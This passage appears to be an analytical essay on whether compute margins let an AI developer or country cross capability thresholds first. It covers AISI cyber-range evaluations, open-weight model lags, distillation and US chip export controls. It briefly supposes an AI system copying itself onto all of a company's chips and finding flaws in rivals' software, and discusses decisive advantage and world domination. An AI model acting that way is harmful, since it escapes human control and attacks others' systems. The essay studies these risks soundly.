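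Developers linked in this way cross together. If a leader is at 0.95 and a follower at 0.75, with transfers of 0.2 in both directions, their joint number is about 1.07, which is above the threshold of 1. In the long run, the leader's gains are about 1.6 times as large as the follower's, but gains at both companies grow at the same rate. A margin can leave one developer alone above the threshold only if the leader's own number exceeds 1 and little of its progress reaches anyone else.

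Burtsev simulates three research environments, each with several competing developers or blocs.

| Environment | Research effort | Feedback delay | Years to first AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.75 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.45 |

In the closed case, the leading laboratory starts exactly at the threshold and the others start below it, with little exchange between them. Their capabilities diverge gradually over successive generations of models. In the open case, no developer is above the threshold on its own, but the group gets from AGI to superintelligence in less than half the time, with a fifth less research effort. The global case has more research effort than either of the others, but exchange is slower and less equal.

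Burtsev chose all these values for illustration, and nobody has measured how strongly one AI developer's progress contributes to another's. The environments also differ in their delays, not only in their openness. In the simulations, secrecy protects the leader's time lead but removes the part of its progress that depends on other people's discoveries.

### How the follower crosses with fewer chips

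A developer puts only part of its total compute into any one model. Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the length of the run, so a developer with fewer chips can make up the difference by devoting a larger share of them to the run or by training for longer.

Suppose the leader has 100,000 chips and uses 20,000 of them for its largest training run. A follower with 50,000 chips can match that run by using 40% of its chips instead of 20%. Followers can often do this, since Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies tend to put a large part of their compute into experiments. But the follower then has 30,000 chips left for experiments and customers, while the leader has 80,000, so a twofold margin overall becomes a margin of about 2.7 in everything except the training run. With a fourfold margin overall, the follower would have only 5,000 chips left,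 one-sixteenth as many as the leader.

Training for longer has a different drawback, which is that the follower has to settle on its methods earlier. If the leader trains for three months, a follower with half as many chips in use needs six months to do the same amount of computation. To finish on the same day, it has to start three months earlier, with the methods it has then. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the follower can't change its methods during the run, its model ends up with about 76% of the leader's effective compute. With tenfold yearly gains it gets 56%, only slightly more than the 50% it would have had from a three-month run.

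Both methods work for a threshold that depends on training a single model, such as a new skill. The leader could respond by concentrating its compute too, but it has to know what to aim for. Before anyone has crossed a threshold, putting most of one's compute into one run is risky. Once the leader has visibly crossed it, the follower knows that the threshold exists and roughly how much compute was enough.

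Concentration is less useful if the benefits come from running many copies of a model at once, as when the copies do research. A follower that trains an equally good model still has fewer chips to run it on, so its research would go more slowly than the leader's even after it crossed the same threshold.

### What the leader can do in the meantime

A time lead of a few months matters only if the leader can do something in those months that the follower cannot undo by catching up. World domination is the extreme case, and Christiano doubted that a small group could achieve it. In a reply that Katja Grace published with her summary, he calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He argued that such a team would normally sell or license its technology, because technology is more useful when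 more people use it.

A reader objected that the team would not have to outproduce the whole economy, because superiority over the world's armies might be enough. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. His arithmetic depends on the starting budget. A developer that spends $50 billion would need a 200-fold increase instead of a 10,000-fold one. Even a 200-fold increase is far more than the 21-fold gap in the A² example. Christiano was less sceptical about countries. According to Kokotajlo's review, he agreed that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily.

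Smaller advantages can last too. Kokotajlo lists several ways a front-runner might extend its lead: it attracts talent and investment because people know it is ahead, it gathers more data from its larger user base, and it can lobby for rules that make it harder for others to enter the market. But he also says that a company that keeps its discoveries to itself gives up the money it could have earned from selling them, and a rival that does sell may overtake it.

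These advantages break the assumption that kept the time lead constant. Under the shared law, a follower that reaches a given level has the same opportunities the leader had there. This is roughly true of scientific discoveries, which the follower can make again, but not of customers who have signed long contracts or chips the leader has already bought with its extra revenue. The second company to reach a level earns less from it than the first did, so its later progress is slower and the time lead begins to grow.

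Much then depends on whether the leader's next step requires only software or also physical work. In two months, an AI system could copy itself onto all the leader's chips or find flaws in other companies' software. Building a factory or equipping an army takes longer, so a follower two months behind would cross the same threshold before the leader had finished.

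## How long have developers kept a new capability to themselves?

Tests of hacking skill have the best public record. On these tests, the leading AI companies matched each other within weeks in 2026. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, took about four to seven months to match them. Much of the record comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that runs the same tests on models from different developers.

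### A simulated attack in 32 steps

One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, without human help, to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete success. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

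| Model | Date | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released 5 February 2026 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | announced 7 April | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | released 23 April | 3 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | reported in May | 6 | – |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | released 16 June | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | released 16 July | 1 | 17 |

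GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Going by public dates, only Anthropic had this ability for about two weeks. The true interval could be longer or shorter, because both companies had working versions before announcing them, and outsiders can't tell when either version could first finish the attack.

The two models were also close on shorter tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives success rates on AISI's expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Both did much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (52.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%), which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview.

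Ten attempts are too few to rank models that finish only some of the time. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, so Opus 4.6 may have had a small chance of finishing even though it failed every attempt. GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's first test, according to Digital Watch, and 3 of 10 in the results from May. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished twice as often as the older one, a bigger difference than the one between the two companies' models in April.

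Counting only complete attacks also makes the change look sharper than it was. The average number of steps completed rose from 16 to 22, a large gain from a starting point well above zero. That number depends on the computing budget. AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit, and expects more tokens to help. A follower whose model stops short might therefore finish the attack by paying for a longer run.

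The network is easier to attack than many real ones because nobody is defending it and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access, but cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

### The open-weight models follow

An open-weight release permanently ends a leader's exclusive access to a capability. Anyone can run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back.

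In AISI's published results, the first such model to carry out a complete attack was Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI tested it with CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports one success in ten attempts. Kimi K3 came out 100 days after Mythos Preview was announced, and its weights were due by 27 July.

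This makes the lead look shorter than it was. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, a model more than five months older, and well below the 22 that Mythos Preview reached in April. By July, four closed models had finished the attack, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. UK AISI and CAISI also gave the models 41 tasks based on recent flaws in browser software. On average, the leading models achieved the most serious level of compromise on 20 of these tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

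AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It measures the lag by matching each open model with the closed models that performed about as well. The current range comes from GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

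The second open model in the study, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on short tasks. On "The Last Ones" it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking even at release. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many more of them. It can't tell whether an open model that stalls partway through an attack lacks a particular hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

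Other estimates fall in or close to the same range.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | about 7 months, longer for DeepSeek |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability (ECI) | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter criterion |
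| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The third and fourth rows come from CAISI (2026), which matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on hacking and with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on overall capability. The last two rows come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Epoch AI's general figure of four months depends on a lenient definition of catching up. For each day between 1 January and 28 May 2026, Epoch took the open model with the highest ECI score and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, an open model can pass this test with a lower estimated score than the closed model. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

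The difference in scores fits the longer figure better. The open models were 8 ECI points behind on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Eight points correspond to about 3.4 times as much effective compute, based on the slope that Cunningham and colleagues found. Effective compute at the frontier usually grows by a factor of 12 to 15 a year, so a gain of that size takes between five and six months.

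Even six months may be too short an estimate. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and that companies with closed models do not always release their best ones. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, it cautions that some companies that host open models may run them badly, which would lower the models' scores on private tests.

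It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a narrower gap in hacking than in 2025, while Epoch's average for general ability rose slightly, from three months to four. AISI also warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The early signs were mixed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. But in October, Epoch still placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

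### A steep rise over time

A benchmark score can rise from near zero to over 60% in six months. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of about 0.5%, by Opus 4.6. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness. This software connects a model to the test and makes scores from different developers comparable.

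Effective compute usually grows by a factor of 3.5 to 4 in six months. If that growth alone had produced the rise, a developer with four times its rival's compute could have been the only one able to solve most of the test. But the two scores come from different companies, and developers also found better training methods over those months. Once the benchmark was public, they could study it and train their models on similar problems. Rivals could have made most of these changes too, so the score could have risen just as steeply if every developer had always had the same number of chips.

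Measuring the effect of a compute margin requires comparing models trained at the same time, with the same methods and data, on different amounts of compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker came close to this comparison using time horizons, and they found a gradual effect.

The most recent jump in hacking ability is even steeper. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*, published on 1 December 2026, covers a simulated network with stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no attack route planted by its designers. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's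 *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Eleven successes in eleven attempts imply a true success rate of at least 76%, at 95% confidence. Most of the transition from failure to success therefore happened between two generations of one company's models. A mistake in the set-up made the test easier by giving the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The mistake doesn't explain why the Astra models succeeded every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, unless only the newer models could use the extra access.

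Zero Energy comes closer than "The Last Ones" to showing a difference in kind, but it can't show how long OpenAI was the only developer with the ability, because AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on it. No one has published how much more compute went into GPT-6 Astra than into GPT-5.6 Sol, so how much additional compute the transition took is also unknown.

### Did compute cause the leads?

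Training-compute estimates are also missing for the leads between companies. Epoch AI's table of models has them for many older systems but not for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without them, nobody outside the companies can tell how much of a lead came from compute and how much from algorithms and data. Anthropic's model may have finished the 32-step attack first because Anthropic trained it on more chips, had better practice tasks, or sent it for testing two weeks earlier.

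The older estimates show how far compute and capability can diverge. Epoch guesses that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, released a month later. On the slope from Cunningham and colleagues, Grok 4 should have scored 13 ECI points higher than GPT-5, but it scored 147.4 and GPT-5 scored 150.0. Epoch labels both compute figures speculative. The scores are also uncertain, but only a very large error in them could hide a 13-point lead.

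Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored 148.2 with roughly 5.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the estimate for GPT-5. At the same slope, that difference in compute would produce a gap of about 16 points, but the actual gap was less than two. Nearly six months of ordinary algorithmic progress would account for a factor of 1.7 in compute, or 3 if algorithms improve tenfold a year. Moonshot would have had to make up the remaining factor of three to five in some other way, such as using better methods than its rivals, training on the outputs of stronger models, or tuning to the benchmarks.

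Z.ai made its latest advance without training a new base model, which is what the first and usually largest stage of training produces. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's announcement: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3." Post-training covers all later stages, including reinforcement learning. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai applied its earlier recipe to a larger and more varied set of practice environments. The advance therefore required those environments as well as extra compute. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* asks how such a small model could match the leading public American ones, and suggests as the simplest explanation that Z.ai is very good at what it does.

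The developers with the most compute have usually had the best models, and those a few months behind have had far less compute. The data support a general link between large compute advantages and leadership, but they can't show that a twofold advantage caused any particular lead.

### Who gets there first, and who follows

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms, which lower the cost of training a model to a given level. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach that level. The performance effect is that each developer, including those that spend the most, gets a better model for the same money. Large investors therefore tend to discover new capabilities first and stay ahead, even as their earlier discoveries spread.

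The 32-step attack fits this account well. An open-weight model first completed it in July, when the best closed models were already succeeding in most of their attempts. Grok 4 shows that the developer that spends the most does not always come first.

Cheaper training is only part of how followers catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference in other ways. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Zhipu AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. A method closes such a gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, so a method both can use leaves the gap unchanged.

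A follower can try to invent better methods than the leader, but Epoch thinks invention probably favours the leaders. Testing ideas takes compute, and the leaders can pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google also developed many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models. Still, scarce compute forces a follower to be efficient, and it may take risks on unusual algorithms that a leader would avoid in an expensive training run. DeepSeek, for instance, invented the reinforcement learning method GRPO.

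Copying the leader's methods takes fewer resources than developing them independently. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and rivals who learn that something works know where to put their effort. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Even a developer that copied perfectly would lose time, because a new training run might take three months. Leaders can copy too, especially from open models. Epoch points out that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could learn everything from others.

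Training on the leader's outputs, often called distillation, is probably the most effective way for other developers to catch up. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion were enough to pass on much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 model to smaller ones. The reduction in compute varied widely between tests, from several-fold on graduate-level science questions to orders of magnitude on a mathematics benchmark.

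Distillation works less well when the student is much smaller than the teacher. On the science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Students may also do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted but worse on other tasks. Epoch's rough guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold gap several times over without closing it.

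A rival with half the leader's compute needs only a twofold gain in efficiency to match it, and Epoch's estimates for distillation alone are larger than that. But those gains come from training student models on much stronger teacher models, and a rival close to the frontier gains less from a model only slightly better than its own. Distillation can help it catch up with the leader more easily than overtake it.

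A leader can also block this kind of copying by keeping its best model to itself or to selected customers, though it then gives up revenue. Copying is also harder if the leader's advantage comes from research done by its own AI. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that such research might widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same, but judged that the gains at the time were noticeable at most. Half a year later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast, so lags measured in early 2026 may be a poor guide to future ones.

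## What do arguments over chip export controls assume about thresholds?

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions are an attempt to control the size of the US compute advantage, and their value depends on what that advantage makes possible. If AI improves smoothly and rivals copy quickly, a larger advantage gives the United States somewhat better models for a few months. The advantage matters much more if it lets the United States cross a threshold with lasting consequences before its rivals do.

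### How large is the margin?

Estimates of the American advantage range from 2 to 31 times, partly because they count different things. Barath Harithas's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts AI chips. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million by the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. China's total consists of 2.7 million Nvidia chips modified for the Chinese market and 1.9 million Huawei chips, excluding smuggled chips.

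Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2023 study of how AI capabilities spread, puts total US computing power at roughly 10 times China's in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). However, the shares in his chart (77% and 12%) give a ratio of about 6. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate of 11 if Washington tightens the controls. The blogger Scott Alexander also starts from a ratio of 10 in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, then adds IFP's projections of the computing power each country would gain in 2026.

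| Source | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of AI chips, end of 2025 | 3.1 times |
| Heim | Total computing power, 2025 | 6 to 10 times |
| Anthropic | Total computing power, with tighter controls | about 11 times |
| Alexander, from IFP | Computing power added in 2026, no smuggling | 31 times |
| Alexander, from IFP | The same, with smuggling | 10 times |
| Alexander, from IFP | The same, if the US sells China advanced chips | about 2 times |

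Only the first and last rows fall between 1.2 and 4, and the first understates the American advantage because American chips are faster on average. Export policy could therefore determine whether the margin between the two countries is small or large.

IFP's figures describe only new chips, but new chips soon provide most of a country's computing power. Suppose the United States starts with ten times China's computing power and triples its own stock in a year, while China adds half as much as the United States does. The ratio then falls from 10 to 2.7.

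Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If effective compute grows 12 to 15 times a year, a tenfold advantage is a lead of 10 to 11 months. If we count only physical training compute, which grows four to five times a year, the lead is 17 to 20 months. Using the growth rate for effective compute, selling China advanced chips would eventually cut the lead to about three months. The AI safety laws that Alexander defends would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training, which would shorten the lead by three days at most.

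### Enough chips for one laboratory

Open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have recently trailed the frontier by about four to seven months, a shorter lag than a tenfold compute margin would suggest. Harithas offers one explanation. He argues that the question is whether China can gather enough chips for at least one of its laboratories to match the American ones, rather than how national totals compare. A cluster of 100,000 chips, about the size of xAI's in Memphis when he wrote, would take 2% of China's projected stock, and a million chips would take 22%.

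His argument depends on an input threshold, a "minimum ante" of chips needed to train a frontier model. He thinks China can meet it for now by combining smuggled, modified and domestic chips. But he expects a single model to need millions of chips by 2030, and he argues that these sources will then no longer be enough.

That conclusion holds only if training runs grow faster than China's stock of chips. If both grow tenfold, a frontier run takes the same share of the stock as before. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans as some evidence that China's stock will fall behind. In that analysis, Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Huawei's output does not include the smuggled chips that Chinese developers also use or the computing power they rent abroad.

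Heim agrees that it is hard to stop a single training run. He compares China to a manufacturer with fewer production lines, which can still make one flagship product but can't make many products cheaply. He expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025, which was too early, judging by the measured lags. He argues that the lasting American advantage is in deployment, because with ten times the computing power, the United States can run about ten times as many AI "workers."

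This argument does not require a threshold, because the benefit grows in proportion to the number of chips. That changes if the AI workers do AI research, which Heim includes among their possible jobs. Once AI does nearly all the research, ten times the chips can support up to ten times as much of it, so the side with more chips can end up with better AI as well as more of it.

However, American companies compete with each other and do not pool their chips. If the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, split equally among five companies, and China put all of its own into one laboratory, each American company would have only twice as much as the Chinese laboratory. The laboratories that might cross a threshold would therefore be much closer in computing power than the two countries.

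### What the lead has to contain

Anthropic puts the current American lead at "at least several months" and thinks it could reach 12 to 24 months by 2028. To get there, it wants Washington to stop chip smuggling, Chinese use of overseas data centers and the distillation of American models. (Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that these measures would restrict.)

An 11-fold compute margin gives a lead of 11 to 12 months at the usual pace, so it supports only the low end of that range. A 24-month lead would require 144 to 225 times as much effective compute. With 11 times the compute, American developers would also need algorithms 13 to 20 times as efficient as China's, or China's computing power would have to grow so slowly that the margin took longer to close.

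Anthropic expects an algorithmic advantage to develop. It argues that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that this feedback loop will tighten as AI does more of the research. The upper end of its forecast therefore depends on the feedback being strong and on keeping the results from spreading.

Anthropic also expects abrupt gains. In its favourable scenario, American models released in 2028 bring advances comparable to Claude Mythos Preview's, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. It says a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks. If so, even a lead of a few months would be valuable, and a further year would matter mainly for slower work such as setting international rules. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line, so its argument depends on a series of smaller thresholds rather than a single final one.

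Alexander's argument depends more on a single threshold. He describes China's strategy as "fast follow", in which it accepts models a year or two behind and tries to win by using AI more widely in factories, robots and weapons. This makes sense if AI improves smoothly, since a slightly worse model in wide use can be worth more than a better one that only answers questions. He thinks the strategy fails if American models pass the threshold of superintelligence while Chinese ones are still approaching it.

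As in Bostrom's argument, whether a lead of about a year is enough depends on how long that transition takes. If it took 2.7 years, as in one of Burtsev's simulations, a follower 11 months behind would begin it about 21 months before the leader finished. If it took about five months, as in his fastest case, the leader would finish before the follower began, and Alexander's argument would be much stronger.

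Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, compare AI to electricity and argue that national success will depend on how widely and safely AI spreads through industry, not on which laboratory first crosses "an ill-defined finish line." Their argument assumes either that no such threshold exists or that rivals will also cross it before the leader's head start has lasting effects.

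Those who argue that China isn't racing towards AGI point to Nvidia's H200 chip. After Washington approved limited exports, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, although it was better than the domestic alternatives. Alexander also thinks that the Chinese mostly do not believe in superintelligence. Both points are about what Beijing expects, which could be wrong.

### When a lead feeds on itself

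Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, replaces these intuitions with a mathematical model of two competing blocs. Sytsma, an economist at RAND, defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which feedback keeps widening the leader's advantage until the follower can no longer restore the balance. In the simplest version, chips are plentiful and investment adjusts quickly. Two gaps between the blocs then change at the rates

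dx/dt = λ_x · x + β · z

dz/dt = ρ · x + λ_z · z

where x is the gap in the quality of AI and z is the gap in how widely each bloc uses it, both on a logarithmic scale. A negative λ means that the gap would close without other influences, for example because the follower imitates the leader. β measures how much wider use improves AI, and ρ measures how much better AI widens its use. If both λs are negative, the lead grows only when

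β · ρ > λ_x · λ_z

If both λs are −0.2 per year, the gaps eventually halve every seven years when β and ρ are both 0.1, and double every seven years when both are 0.3.

Whether a lead grows or fades depends on the strength of the feedback, not the size of the initial lead, so the threshold is the same for a 1.2-fold lead and a tenfold lead. The initial size affects only the timing. If the logarithm of the gap doubles every seven years, a tenfold gap becomes a hundredfold gap in seven years, while a 1.2-fold gap takes about 32 years to grow that large.

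A lead can also grow because the leader reinvests its income in hardware. If a shortage of chips limits how widely AI is used, this happens when

β · μ > λ_x · (λ_h + μ)

where μ is how strongly a gap in income increases the gap in hardware, and λ_h is the rate at which the hardware gap would otherwise close. With λ_x and λ_h at −0.2 and μ at 0.1, the lead grows if β is above 0.2. But 0.1 is the top of Sytsma's range and represents a wartime effort of about 10% of GDP. At the bottom of the range, which reflects recent spending on cloud computing, μ is 0.003 and no value of β that he considers is high enough.

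Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of them, the system was stable and early leads faded. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A head start of 24 months instead of three barely changed the share of stable cases, but with fast investment it raised the share reaching a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%.

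The finding that about half the simulations reached a hundredfold gap depends heavily on what he assumed. He drew λ_x evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about five in eight simulations, meaning that a lead in AI quality helped the leader extend that lead. These simulations produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps, so the leader reached such a gap in about 78% of simulations with self-reinforcing AI progress and about 5% of the others. The simulations cannot show whether AI progress is self-reinforcing in the real world.

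The upper limit of 0.5 is also a rough estimate. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for AI quality, and that the leader keeps a quarter of its gain after followers imitate it. The last figure is an assumption about spillover and would be zero if followers copied everything. The calculation estimates how much faster the leader improves, whereas λ_x measures how much a gap adds to its own growth. The two are equal only when the leader's AI is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

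Sytsma also tested attempts to slow the leader after its income had reached five times the follower's. The strongest set of measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12% of cases with it. In these tests the follower acts against the leader, so they provide little evidence on whether American controls on China work. In a shorter essay with the same title, Sytsma suggests that export controls may be "necessary but not sufficient", because a country could also gain an advantage by using AI more widely or building more infrastructure.

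### Why the gap stayed narrow

Both Anthropic and its critics accept that Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones, but they disagree about why. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the gap narrowed over three years of tightening controls, and that the controls may have helped narrow it by pushing China to develop cheap, open models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that progress depends less and less on raw computing power and that Chinese laboratories are adapting to the limits.

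Anthropic blames leaks in the controls. It cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia, and it accuses Chinese labs of distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It also replies that better algorithms multiply the value of compute rather than replace it. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* rejects the claim that the controls have sped up China's chip industry.

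A narrow gap under leaky controls fits both accounts. To choose between them, we would need to know how far behind China would be without controls, or with controls that worked. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite usage on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Chinese open-weight models there went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. This is evidence that the models have spread, but low prices may explain it as well as ability does.

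The US government briefly tried to restrict the models themselves. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The Atlantic Council reports that access returned on 1 July, after the department lifted the restrictions.

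### The rule of November 2026

The latest change targets rented computing power. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on data centers outside the United States, which took effect three days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center they know will give companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The department will decide applications case by case. It also formally withdrew the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced.

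The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In three months at 40% of their top speed, they would perform roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, less than half the estimate for Kimi K2.5. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies.

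The limit covers a single data center or a group of linked ones, so it fits Harithas's concern about concentration better than Heim's concern about total capacity. A Chinese company could not rent a large training cluster unless someone obtained a licence, but it could in principle serve customers from many small, unlinked sites. The new licensing requirements also do not address distillation, one of the main leaks Anthropic wants closed.

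The rule also leaves some chip sales to China unrestricted, because existing controls cover only the most advanced chips. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI* quotes President Trump, on the day of the announcement, calling sales of the other chips "a good thing, not a bad thing."
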